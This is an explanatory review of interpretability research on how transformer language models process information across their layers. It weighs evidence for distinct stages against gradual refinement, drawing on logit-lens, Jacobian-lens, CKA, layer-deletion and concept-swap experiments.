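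The new name, residual calibration, also changes the claim. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. An overconfident model has to become less certain to be better calibrated, which raises entropy, so a fall in entropy alone can't show that calibration has improved. Joshi and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They tested several open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that the models adjusted their confidence in the later layers, after becoming certain of a choice. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy. However, they conclude that the whole forward pass shapes calibration, which weakens the case for giving it a separate stage.

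### A late switch from the question to the answer

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested the transition to prediction with a different kind of intervention. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B all 144 versions of a calendar question, such as what month falls a given number of months after another. When only the scores of the twelve months were considered, the models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of the questions correctly, respectively.

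Suppose a model is asked which month comes two months after March. One intervention edits the question by changing the vector for "March" at a given layer. It adds the difference between the average vectors for "June" and "March" at that layer, each averaged over all the prompts that mention that month. If the later layers still depend on the edited vector, the model should now favour August over May. The other intervention edits the answer by changing the vector at the last token. It adds the average difference between that vector in prompts for which the model predicts August and in prompts for which it predicts May.

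Editing the question had the dominant effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and editing the answer did in the last third. The pattern was the same when the researchers edited the interval instead of the month, so it wasn't caused by the starting point and the answer both being months.

Some such switch must happen in any transformer that answers correctly. Before attention copies the month to the last position, the vector there contains no answer to edit. Afterwards, changing the original month no longer affects the answer. Haim and McNamee's more informative finding is that the transition is sharp and occurs at a similar relative depth in three models from different developers.

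With another method, they also found a change around the depth at which editing the answer began to work. They took the vector of the fourth token from the end of each of a thousand Wikipedia passages and tested, across every pair of passages, whether a smaller angle between the vectors went with more similar predictions. There was no relationship in the early layers, but a clear one appeared in the last phase. Because the two methods use different text and measure different things, their agreement is better evidence of a boundary than either result alone. But how sharp the transition looks depends on which tokens one compares. When the researchers used the full stop at the end of each passage instead, the relationship strengthened gradually with depth.

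In the late layers, changing only the direction of the last token's vector was enough to redirect the prediction, but changing only its length failed at every layer. At the very end of the network, the length change was almost certain to fail, because making a vector longer multiplies all the token scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. In the early layers, changing only the direction of the vectors for the question's words did not redirect the prediction. That failure is harder to interpret because this edit replaced each vector's direction outright, while the earlier edit added a difference to the vector.

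Haim and McNamee also computed the participation ratio, a global measure of dimension, for the last tokens of many passages, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. The ratio rose and fell in the early layers, then levelled off. This is what one would expect if the valley in other global measures comes from the massive activation at the first token, which their sample excludes.

The calendar experiment places the switch somewhat later than the midpoint of the model, where Lad and colleagues say prediction ensembling begins. The models differ, and an arithmetic question may take more layers to process than an average token of web text. Haim and McNamee acknowledge that they ran the interventions on only one type of task and that it is unclear how far the result generalizes.

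### Is there a boundary at the midpoint?

Lad and colleagues' best evidence for a boundary is in an appendix, where they looked more closely at swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. These models have similar numbers of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24. After a swap, the researchers recorded what each MLP block added to the residual stream and compared its direction with what the block normally adds and with what the block it replaced normally adds.

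In the region that Lad and colleagues assign to feature engineering, a block run one place early produced output closer to the usual output of the block it replaced than to its own. Its output depended heavily on its position, as one would expect under iterative refinement. This changed sharply about halfway through the network. Blocks in the second half kept producing their own usual output when moved, and that output was nearly perpendicular to their neighbours'. The researchers interpret this change as a transition from iterative refinement to specialized work.

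This is stronger evidence of separate stages than the plain deletion results, because the same intervention has a different kind of effect on either side of the boundary. It also suggests that stages and iterative refinement can coexist, since a model could refine in one range of layers and specialize in another. CKA scores, which measure how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, also show blocks of similar layers.

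Measurements of the attention heads also changed about halfway through both Pythia and GPT-2, but in different directions. In the second half of Pythia, the heads became more sensitive to their position and less like their neighbours, while in GPT-2 they became more alike and more redundant. Only the MLP results therefore point to more specialized work in the second half of both models. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has room for this redundancy because it has more layers, but with only two models, that explanation is hard to separate from others, such as the use of dropout in training GPT-2 or the parallel layout of Pythia's layers.

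The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in more than one stage, and that individual tokens may not follow the average path. The last limit affects how to read nearly all of their graphs. If every token switched abruptly from building features to forming a prediction, but did so at different layers from 10 to 20, the average over a million tokens would show a smooth slope across those layers. The graph would look the same if every token changed gradually.

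If tokens do switch at different depths, each token's processing has distinct stages, but the stages don't correspond to fixed groups of layers. To find the layers that compute an answer, a researcher would have to locate the switch for that particular input. The calendar questions partly avoid this problem because they all have the same form, so their switches are more likely to happen at similar depths. This may be one reason Haim and McNamee found a sharp transition.

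## Do the middle layers have a code of their own?

The middle layers of a language model may hold information in a format of their own that the logit lens can't decode. Alternatively, a vector halfway through might just be a mixture of the input and output formats, with the input format fading out as the output format comes in. In that case, "re-coding" would refer only to the transition between those two formats.

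Prompts in several languages help to separate these cases, because the same meaning corresponds to different tokens.

### English in the middle of a French-to-Chinese translation

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), and leaves the Chinese blank. The researchers chose Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, so that they could track the probability of both through the layers. If the middle layers held only a mixture of the input and output formats, they should contain French, Chinese or both.

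English appeared in the middle layers. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability, and the entropy was about 14 bits out of a possible 15. The probability of the English word then rose sharply and declined again, while that of the Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was similar when the whole prompt was in Chinese and the task was to fill in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

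Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space", which lies closer to English than to other languages but is partly perpendicular to the directions that represent tokens. They prefer this to the popular interpretation that such models think in English and translate at the end. The logit lens would exaggerate this closeness to English. If the unembedding gives "flower" a score of 10 and the Chinese word a score of 6, the English word comes out e⁴, or about 55, times as probable, even if both scores come mostly from a part of the vector that has nothing to do with either language.

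### Does the shared code depend on English?

If the lean comes from the training text, a model trained mostly on another language should lean towards that language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found this in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens, and English dominated only near the end. The paper also confirmed the English lean on ordinary text. Given passages from Chinese Wikipedia, Llama 3 favoured the English translation of the next token over the Chinese token from about layer 17 to 31 of 32.

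The most informative model is BLOOM, whose training text was fairly balanced between languages. No language dominated its middle layers, and the tokens closest to its vectors were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet translations had similar vectors there. Wu and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences by cosine similarity. They subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other, since all the vectors in a layer can point in much the same direction whatever the text. The remaining similarity was highest in the middle layers of all four models they tested, including BLOOM.

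BLOOM therefore seems to have a shared format that doesn't resemble any language when decoded with the logit lens. Such a format is hard to explain as a mixture of input and output formats, and it suggests that English is incidental to the shared format in Llama.

Wu and colleagues found similar overlaps between text and computer code, images and audio. In arithmetic, the vector for "5+3" was most similar to that for "five plus three", but it was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. This might mean the model had computed the sum, but expressions with different values often contain much larger numbers, so a rough encoding of size could produce part of the effect. Comparing expressions that equal 8 with ones that equal 7 or 9 would be a better test.

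To test whether later layers use the shared code, the researchers used English words to change the middle-layer vectors while the model processed another language or another kind of data. The output changed accordingly. In a later experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, for the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

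These interventions show that the English-leaning directions affect the output, but they would have the same effect in a model that translated through English. To tell such a model from one with a shared code, one could remove only the part of the vector that distinguishes "flower" from its translations. If the model still produced the right Chinese word, the concept would not depend on its English form. For now, the results from Baichuan-2 and BLOOM are better evidence for a shared code that leans towards whichever language dominated training.

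### Rules that carry over to new words

A shared vector for "flower" might still reflect vocabulary, because models learn which words are translations of each other. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead used patterns of repetition, which can stay the same when all the words change. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA.

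They compared the two vocabularies at each layer with centered kernel alignment:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

Here K is a table of how similar each pair of sequences is in the first vocabulary, L is the same table for the second, and HSIC measures how much two tables vary together. The score is close to 1 if sequences that are similar in one vocabulary have counterparts that are similar in the other. The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the rule from sequences in one vocabulary and tested them on sequences in the other.

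In the main model, Qwen3-8B, both the CKA score and the probes' accuracy rose in the middle layers. Probes for the last visible word became less accurate at similar depths. Zhang and colleagues report the same broad pattern in four other models, although its position and sharpness varied.

The CKA result is weaker than the probe result. Half of its rules have three items and half have four, so a layer that registered only length would also score well. The probes used rules of equal length, but each sequence ended with the first three words of a new example, which narrows six possible rules to two. A probe that detected only the pattern of those three words could be right half the time. That pattern is still abstract, since it has to transfer to new words, but detecting it doesn't require inferring the rule from the earlier examples. The probes also read only what each layer adds to the residual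 stream, so when accuracy for individual words drops, the words may still be there from an earlier layer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the middle layers used fewer dimensions, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that the number of dimensions peaked in the middle of similar models. Both studies estimated dimension locally, but they sampled different vectors. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors from unrelated passages, while Zhang and colleagues took up to 30 successive vectors from each of 50 answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zhang and colleagues' result describes how the model's state varies while it writes such answers, so it can't show that the code for the repetition rules is compact.

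### Why removing a few heads can do more damage than deleting a layer

To find the parts of the model that transform information, Zhang and colleagues recorded the length of each attention head's output at every step of ten GSM8K answers. For pairs of heads, they estimated how much information the two lengths at one step contain about the two lengths at the next. They counted information available from either head alone towards a preservation score, and information available only from both together towards a composition score. Heads with high composition scores were most common in the middle layers.

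They next removed heads one after another and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the high-composition heads and slowest when they started with the high-preservation ones. The comparison with randomly chosen heads doesn't fully separate the type of head from its depth, because the high-composition heads are mostly in the middle layers while the random ones came from nearly all layers. Removing random heads from the middle layers alone would show whether a head's score matters apart from its depth.

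Lad and colleagues had found that deleting a whole middle layer usually leaves the top prediction unchanged. The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from grammar and nearby words. Suppose 2 tokens in every 100 depend on an intermediate result, and an intervention spoils all of those and no others. The damaged model would still agree with the original on 98% of tokens, but it could get nearly every maths problem wrong, because one wrong number early in an answer affects everything after it.

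The interventions also differ in how well the rest of the network can compensate. Neighbouring layers can often make up for the loss of a single layer, but removing the most important heads from many layers also removes the possible substitutes.

Zhang and colleagues also skipped whole layers and measured how much this changed later layers' updates, relative to their normal size. Skipping middle layers caused the largest changes. This is also consistent with the deletion results, because later updates can change a great deal without changing which token the model ranks highest.

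### A lens for the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method for reading middle layers that doesn't assume they share the output's format. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a vector in the middle of the network affects the final vectors, and uses that estimate to translate the middle vector into words.

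Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ the final vector at the same or a later position t′. For each layer, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over many positions in a thousand prompts. The derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of each component of the middle vector on each component of the final one. Averaging it keeps the effects that a direction has in general and cancels those peculiar to one prompt. The lens then applies the output step to J_ℓh_ℓ instead of h_ℓ. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

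Suppose that a push along direction A in a middle layer usually becomes a push along direction B by the final layer, where the unembedding decodes it as "spider". In the middle layer, the logit lens checks for B and detects nothing, while the Jacobian lens checks for A. A related method, the tuned lens, also uses a correction for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction and so tends to miss intermediate steps.

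When Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. They took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answers themselves, so the intermediate concept wasn't just the answer in another form.

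These readable concepts occupied a band from about 38% to 92% of the depth. Readouts from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly gave the next token. Several statistics changed near the same depths, but all of them came from the lens, which may fail in the early layers. In a check that didn't use the lens, the researchers replaced a country's name with a weighted mixture of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the resulting vector shifted smoothly as they changed the weights. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

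### A small part of the vector does much of the reasoning

At any position, about 25 of the lens's word directions were active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The rest of the vector included features for syntax and bookkeeping.

That small share had a large effect. In one test, the researchers averaged vectors from prompts that implied an unstated concept, then split the average into the part that the word directions could reproduce and the remainder. Swapping the first part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they prevented it from influencing the word directions. Because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, those directions have an advantage in tests where the model merely names a concept. It is more surprising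 that they also carry a concept the model uses to work out a different word.

A possible mechanism is that later layers are unusually sensitive to these directions. In the middle band, the next MLP block amplified them up to about ten times as strongly as it amplified random directions.

The researchers then suppressed the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, sparing any word that the intact model was about to produce. The strongest version reduced accuracy to near zero on the questions that require reasoning through an unstated step, but left most next-token predictions on ordinary text unchanged.

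| Little affected by suppression | Badly impaired |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unstated intermediate step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Analogies and decoding a cipher |
| Judging sentiment or grammar | Translation and summarizing |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

On the impaired tasks, Sonnet 4.5 dropped well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on GSM8K maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues' removals did hurt written-out answers, so they must have damaged something besides these word directions.

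### Several codes in the same layers

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also found that a model can represent the same information in two ways. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour". But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it evidently kept a second representation of the language that the swap did not affect. Similarly, the model could break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When it was asked for the length of a line, the number appeared, and changing that number changed the answer.

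*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses a further division within the middle band. In one experiment, a passage hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the late part of the band made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the early part barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when told to name a different country, the model said "France" about five times as often. The model therefore uses the same concept differently at different depths of the band.

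Dehaene and Naccache also note that the word directions share their neurons with everything else in the layer, whereas their theory predicts dedicated neurons in the brain. They suggest that successive layers could serve some of the function that repeated activity over time serves in the brain. They also think the 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since many of the words are related. In lists of unrelated words, only one or two of the words were present in any single layer. Their commentary is informed, but it isn't an independent replication. They wrote it while exchanging ideas with the Anthropic team, and some of the experiments they discuss came out of that exchange. Both papers also discuss consciousness, which the findings about depth don't settle.

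The middle layers therefore seem to re-code information, but into several overlapping codes. One part of the vector represents concepts in a form that many later computations can use, and this form is biased towards the main language of the training text. Other parts hold grammar, line lengths and whatever else the model needs to continue a text, and this information often doesn't pass through the first part. It isn't clear that the translation, repetition and word-direction experiments all found the same shared code, because each used a different method, mostly on different models.

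Measurements of whole layers, such as cosine similarity, CKA and counts of dimensions, depend mostly on the parts of a vector that vary most. If the code used for flexible reasoning accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, it could change completely between two layers that look nearly identical by those measures.

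## Are there boundaries between stages, or is the change gradual?

The codes in a network's middle layers could begin and end at definite layers, or each could appear and disappear gradually. On the gradual view, known as iterative refinement, every layer slightly improves the same running estimate, and any reported boundary is an arbitrary division of a continuous change. Some reported boundaries seem to come from the choice of scale or from a few unusual inputs. Others are harder to explain this way, especially where experiments track how one layer's computation affects later layers.

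### The case for gradual change

The idea comes from research on residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers whose layers add updates to a running vector, as a transformer's layers do. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber argued in 2016 that these networks learn a form of iterative estimation, and Jastrzębski and colleagues argued in 2017 that residual connections encourage it.

A short calculation suggests why. Let h be the running vector, L(h) the prediction error if the output step read h directly, and Δ the update a layer adds. If the update is small,

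L(h + Δ) ≈ L(h) + Δ · ∇L(h)

where ∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Any small update that points partly against the gradient lowers the error. Every layer can therefore help in the same way, without waiting for the previous layer to finish a particular job.

Lad and colleagues found that deleting a middle layer usually leaves a language model's top prediction unchanged. The view that change is gradual explains this, because it holds that each layer makes only one of many small corrections. Methods that read a prediction from each layer, such as the logit lens and the tuned lens (2023), also show the prediction approaching the final one layer by layer. But a network with distinct stages could produce a similar pattern, because each completed stage would make the final answer easier to predict.

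The most regular pattern comes from He and Su (2023), who reported in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* that each layer of a trained classifier separates the classes by a roughly constant factor. Let D be the spread of the examples within each class, relative to the distance between classes. If each layer multiplies D by the same factor ρ, then after l layers

D_l = ρ^l · D_0

If each layer multiplies a quantity by ρ = 0.7, a starting value of 1 falls to 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.17 over five layers. Every layer reduces its input by the same 30%, so the values form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the first two layers account for 61% of the fall and the curve then flattens, which looks like an early stage of large changes followed by a separate stage of small ones.

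Conversely, steady growth can look like a sharp boundary between stages. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, measured the length of the residual-stream vector in Qwen3 models, averaged over the tokens the models wrote while reasoning. The length stayed low through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in about the last 25% of layers. The researchers interpret this rise as a distinct state of intense reasoning. But if the length grew by 10% at every layer of a 36-layer model, about 60% of the total growth would still occur in the last nine layers. Qwen3's growth may be less regular, and plotting the length on a logarithmic scale would help show whether the growth rate changes.

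They also found that features linked to reasoning, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders, became more active at the same depth. This adds less support than it seems to, because their proof shows that, under their assumptions, the squared length of the vector roughly equals the sum of the squared feature activations, so vector length and feature activity should rise together. The vectors were also longer when a model reasoned than when it answered directly, but this difference was present across the layers and just grew larger in the later ones.

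### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk et al., 2023) argues that image classifiers have two stages. The early layers build features that a linear classifier can separate, and the later layers, called the "tunnel", mostly compress them. This seems to conflict with the law of data separation, in which every layer improves class separation by the same factor.

The same network can show a boundary by one measure and gradual change by another. Suppose that two classes have their centres at −1 and 1, and that the examples in each class have a standard deviation of 0.2. A linear probe already tells them apart almost perfectly. If later layers reduce the standard deviation to 0.02, the variance within each class falls a hundredfold, but the probe's accuracy can barely improve. Accuracy therefore levels off, while D may keep falling by the same factor with each layer. The later layers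 may still be doing the same kind of work as the earlier ones.

How many layers are redundant in this way depends partly on how much deeper a network is than it needs to be. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that doubling the depth of an image classifier improved its accuracy, but larger increases hurt it. At eight times the original depth, more than half of the network had representations very similar to those of the last layer.

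### How a few images can create a block of similar layers

That comparison used CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The score can be 1 even if one layer has more neurons than the other or its vectors are all rotated. Researchers often plot the scores for all pairs of layers as a grid, where a run of similar layers appears as a bright square. Lad and colleagues use the squares in their grids for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B as part of their evidence for stages.

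Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found large squares, or blocks, in ResNets that were wide or deep relative to their training data. Smaller networks also developed blocks when trained on less data. The blocks appeared mostly in the later layers, and their exact size and position varied between training runs.

Rewriting the CKA formula in terms of variances helps to explain them. Let λ_i be the variance along a layer's i-th principal direction, and u_i the positions of all the inputs along it, scaled to length 1. If μ_j and v_j are the same quantities for the other layer, then

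CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) · √(Σ_j μ_j²))

The CKA formula multiplies the variances, so one direction with very high variance can determine the score. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has ten directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. Their CKA is 10,000/10,010, or 0.999. Without the shared direction, it is 0. In the ResNets with blocks, the first direction accounted for most of the variance, and removing it nearly eliminated the blocks.

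The same team later looked for the images responsible. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that most images had small values along the first direction, while a few had values orders of magnitude larger. Within each network, these dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one trained network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Solid blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while solid white ones had much less effect.

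When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined of a 164-layer ResNet. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The block therefore mostly reflected how the layers treat a small group of images, not the other 90%. They could also prevent blocks from forming by limiting the dominant direction during training, without hurting generalization.

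Two kinds of structure don't depend on the dominant images in the same way. One is redundancy. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted layers from within the blocks in their 2020 experiments, accuracy often barely changed. The other is the layout the designers chose. Standard ResNets process an image at several successive scales, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that layers at the same scale resemble one another more than they resemble layers at other scales. As with AlexNet and VGG11, a boundary between these groups is poor evidence that networks develop stages on their own.

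It isn't clear how far this objection applies to language models. Lad and colleagues computed their CKA maps from the last token of each text, which should mostly exclude the massive activation at the first token, but a few unusual texts could still dominate the scores. Recomputing the maps without the most extreme 1% and 10% of texts would be a simple way to check this.

### A change halfway through Llama

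*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides stronger evidence for a boundary. Its experiments used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly on ten GSM8K maths problems. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, several measurements changed near the middle of the network.

One measure was the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream. Some decline is built into the architecture, since the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a perpendicular update of length 1, the relative size would fall gradually, to about 0.32 after 10 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80. In Llama, by contrast, the relative size held up through the first half and then dropped sharply, especially for attention, before rising again in the last few layers.

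The updates also changed direction. After the first few layers, most updates in the first half pointed partly against the existing vector, which suggests they were erasing information. Around the middle, they began to point along it, which suggests they were strengthening what was there. Csordás and colleagues caution that this reading may fail where features overlap. They also note that an update that both erases and adds features would look like erasure alone.

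They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the updates of later layers. The changes were large when the skipped layer was in the first half and small when it was in the second. The late layers still mattered for predicting the current token, but they made little use of one another's results. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, most of those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the final prediction at about this depth.

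These changes are not fully independent. A layer's output at one token can affect later tokens only if attention in a higher layer carries it to them. If attention contributes much less in the second half of the network, that could explain both the smaller updates and the weak effect on later tokens. Still, a change in how layers depend on one another is closer to a change of function than a block on a similarity map is.

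It also fits Lad and colleagues' layer swaps, in which MLP blocks from the second half of the network kept producing their usual output when moved. Lad and colleagues call the work of these blocks specialized, while Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of Llama as refining the prediction. In both cases the late layers make largely independent contributions, even though the two labels seem opposed.

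The change was weaker in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early layers mostly gathered information without building on one another's outputs. The model began combining information across tokens only around layer 40, and a single layer did most of the combining. This model may also have a boundary between stages, but the kinds of work it separates would differ from those in Llama.

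Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use later layers more for harder problems. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance, which rises when later layers matter more. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions. The researchers conclude that the models don't build an answer from intermediate results.

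That conclusion is too strong for language models in general. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a model can build an answer on an intermediate concept. A model could also complete a short chain of steps within the same range of layers it uses for easier problems, which would leave the depth score unchanged. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained only on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, although the researchers judged this by inspecting a few examples. Llama's fixed division may therefore be partly due to its training on general text.

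### Sharp steps in maths problems

Boundaries look sharpest when researchers keep the task and the token position fixed. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) uses school maths problems built from templates, so the names and numbers vary but the structure stays the same. Qu and Gomes examined the vector just before the answer in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B.

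At layer 22, vectors for problems from different templates became less alike, while those from the same template did not. The accuracy of linear probes for which words had appeared in the story fell from 78% to 53%, close to chance. At layer 40, vectors from the same template also began to differ, and the accuracy of a probe for the numbers in the problem rose from chance to 77%. Qu and Gomes interpret these changes as the model removing the story and later inserting the numbers into a plan.

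Interventions supported the second boundary. The researchers replaced the vectors for the question with those from a problem that had different numbers, then let the model write out its solution. The replacement had 62% of its full effect at layer 39 but only 26% at layer 40. Transplanting only the attention output at the answer position had an effect at layer 40 and none immediately afterwards. The boundary is real, but it looks more like a single transfer of information than the start of a long stage.

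The researchers used another intervention to support the planning stage they place between these changes, from layer 23 to 36. Removing 297 attention heads from these layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems the model had solved. In a sample of the resulting failures, 91% involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% when the researchers removed random heads from other layers. If layers on either side of a boundary have separate functions, damaging them should cause different kinds of errors. However, the random heads were mostly unimportant, and removing them left accuracy at 98%. Removing equally influential heads from other layers would be a better control.

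Models process logic problems in a similar order, but with less definite boundaries between stages. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models facts such as "A is True", an expression to evaluate and a query. They replaced the activations for each part with an average, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the expression in the middle and the query in the late layers, even when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. The ranges overlapped, and Chen and colleagues stress the order rather than exact cut-offs. These results support a shared sequence of stages, but the change from one stage to the next may be gradual.

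### Do the reported boundaries match?

Researchers have placed boundaries at many different depths:

| Study | Model | What changes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Several language models | Broad mixing stops; later, entropy recovers | About 20% and 85% |
| Gurnee and colleagues (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Concepts become readable; later, mainly the next token is | 38% and 92% |
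| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Later layers stop building on the result | About 50% |
| Haim and McNamee | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | Editing the answer works better than editing the question | About 67% |
| Qu and Gomes | Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B | Story words stop being readable | 28%, 26%, 48% |
| Qu and Gomes | The same three models | Numbers reach the answer position | 50%, 76%, 77% |
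| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | Qwen3 models | Vectors grow sharply longer | About 75% |

Most of these numbers don't contradict one another, because they refer to different events. There is no obvious reason for a massive activation to appear at the point where story words disappear from one position. The similar figures of 75% and 77% don't show agreement either, since one refers to the length of vectors and the other to the arrival of numbers.

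A few of the measurements are comparable. Haim and McNamee's switch and the arrival of numbers in maths problems both concern when the position that produces the answer has received the necessary information from the question, but the estimates range from 50% to 77% of the network's depth. The two results from 70-billion-parameter Llama models agree on the midpoint, probably because both reflect attention bringing in the last of the question's information.

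Comparing models by percentage of depth also assumes that stages lengthen in proportion to the network. The first and last stages could instead each need a fixed number of layers. If each needed 15, together they would take up nearly all of a 32-layer model but leave 50 middle layers in an 80-layer one. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence against fixed lengths. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of the separately trained 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle of one model with the middle of the other.

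This comparison covers only one pair of models from one family. Across families, the first boundary in maths problems varied from about a quarter of the network's depth to nearly half. The comparison also cannot show whether the change is gradual or happens in stages, because stretching a three-stage network would stretch each stage.

### How a summary can hide or create an edge

Averaging over tokens can blur sharp changes that happen at different depths for different tokens, as it may in Lad and colleagues' graphs. It can also produce a sharp change that most tokens don't undergo. If 99 of 100 tokens have vectors of length 10 at every layer, and the remaining token's vector jumps from length 10 to 10,000 at layer 5, the average length jumps from 10 to about 110.

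Taking the maximum can make a series of separate changes look like one abrupt change. Suppose that ten problems stop depending on information in the question, one at each layer from 31 to 40. The average dependence falls steadily across those layers, but the maximum stays high until layer 40 and then collapses. Csordás and colleagues used the maximum over tokens and prompts when they skipped layers, because a model may need some late layers only rarely. This choice strengthens the evidence that the second half of the layers has a weak influence, since no token in the sample showed a strong effect. But it makes the location and sharpness of the edge less informative about a typical token.

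Publishing the curves for individual tokens alongside the summary would show whether most tokens change at the same layer.

### How small updates can add up to a change of function

The residual stream can change gradually even when layers switch to a different function, because the stream accumulates the updates from every layer. Suppose that each of the first 20 layers adds 1 unit along direction A, and each later layer adds 1 unit along a perpendicular direction B. The stream is (20, 0) after layer 20 and (20, 1) after layer 21. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, so the stream appears almost unchanged, but the updates from layers 20 and 21 have a similarity of 0.

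In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers stayed close to 1 throughout the network, even where the updates switched from opposing the existing vector to reinforcing it. Similarly, a summary measure such as the separation between classes can change steadily even if different layers change it by different means.

*SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) suggests how a network might combine distinct stages with gradual change, because its late layers could do without attention even though the network as a whole still needed it. Kumar and Srinivasan trained models from scratch with no attention in the top third of the layers, adding MLP blocks to keep the number of parameters about the same. This changed prediction error very little in models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In the smaller models, where they also tried other proportions, performance fell significantly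 when fewer than about half of the attention layers remained.

Kumar and Srinivasan also made each pair of neighbouring MLP blocks in the attention-free part share weights. In the largest model, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.54 to 10.75, compared with 10.67 for the ordinary version. Neighbouring late layers could apparently perform the same operation twice with little loss, as iterative refinement would predict, even though only the early layers needed attention. However, these models were trained under the constraints from the start, so an ordinary transformer may divide its work differently.

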